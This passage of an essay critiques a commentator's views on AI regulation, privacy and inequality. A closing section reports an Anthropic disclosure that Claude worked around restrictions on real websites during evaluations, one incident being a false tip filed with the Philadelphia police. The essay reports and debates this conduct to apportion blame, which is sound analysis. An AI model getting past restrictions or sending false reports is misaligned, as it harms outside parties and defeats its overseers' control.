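Rouyet's comments on regulation date from when the Act was still a proposal. He told El Comercio's readers that it sorted AI into four levels of risk, from "minimal" to "unacceptable", and gave a government's use of AI to know a citizen better as an example of the forbidden level. That example is too broad. The Commission's proposal banned public authorities from scoring people's behaviour or character when the score led to unjustified treatment, and the final Act extended this ban to companies. Neither text outright forbids a tax office from using software to look for undeclared income, although this is also a way of getting to know citizens better.

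He is at his best on privacy. He points out that a seemingly harmless browser can reveal whether someone goes more often to bookshops or to bars, which affects their freedom as well as their privacy. Readers need no technical knowledge to follow the example, and most can guess what their own browser would show. The example also shows a limit of the advice in his talk, because a browser will collect this data however ethically someone uses it. In the same article, Meseguer recommends clear laws on personal data that companies have to obey, which suits this harm better than relying on individual conduct.

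Rouyet's other theme is inequality. He expects the gaps that new technologies create to keep growing, and asks whether Mark Zuckerberg is planning to bring the metaverse, Meta's virtual world, to Sierra Leone, or whether Tesla's robot, at about 20,000 dollars, is meant for the Ethiopian market. These rhetorical questions are a little unfair, since almost every expensive product reaches rich countries first. They have also dated, because price is a weaker barrier for generative AI than his examples suggest. A free chatbot on a cheap phone costs far less than a humanoid robot, although a person in Sierra Leone still needs a connection and a model that works well in Krio.

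Rouyet discusses all this calmly. The dangers he describes are familiar and mostly present, and they come from companies and governments. In both the talk and the DES profile, he asks the public to think about what it wants from technology. A general reader can act on that, so it may be more useful than a warning about extinction that gives her nothing to do.

The El Comercio article mentions the risk that machines become fully autonomous and disobey or fail to perform the functions people designed them for, and adds that literature and cinema have explored it. The newspaper presents this in its own words, not as Rouyet's view. The lack of a quotation from him doesn't show that he dismisses the risk, because a reporter decides which remarks to print. His warning that machines will decide what we want from technology is also about losing control, but through our inattention rather than the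 machines' disobedience.

### When no user chose the behaviour

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was one of these incidents. The police site marked it as spam, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, October 2026).

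A defender of Rouyet's emphasis can point to many human decisions here. People at Anthropic chose to test the model on the live internet rather than on a copy of the internet. They set the restrictions and decided how closely to watch the results, and for two months nobody noticed the tip or told the police. The company's response was also a human decision about how to use the model. On this reading, Claude's behaviour is a hazard like a chemical plant's, and Anthropic was responsible for containing it.

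However, no user asked for this behaviour. Rouyet's Rembrandt machine "painted what they told it to", whereas a model that works around a restriction does something people had tried to prevent. Good intentions among everyone using it would not have stopped it. The people responsible also needed to know how the model tends to act when something blocks its way, which is a largely technical question about the machine. To act ethically, the makers of such a system have to ask whether the system itself behaves well, which is the worry Rouyet would have us set aside.

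I think the first reading is better on blame, and it gets stronger with time. Before the first such incident, a developer might fairly have said that nobody could foresee a model filing a false police report. After October 2026, no developer who gives a model the same freedom can say that, even if the next incident involves a different form on a different site. The second reading is more informative about risk, though. A reader who has learned to look for careless companies and malicious users would not think to ask what a well-meant test might do to people outside it, such as the Philadelphia police, who were not using Claude.
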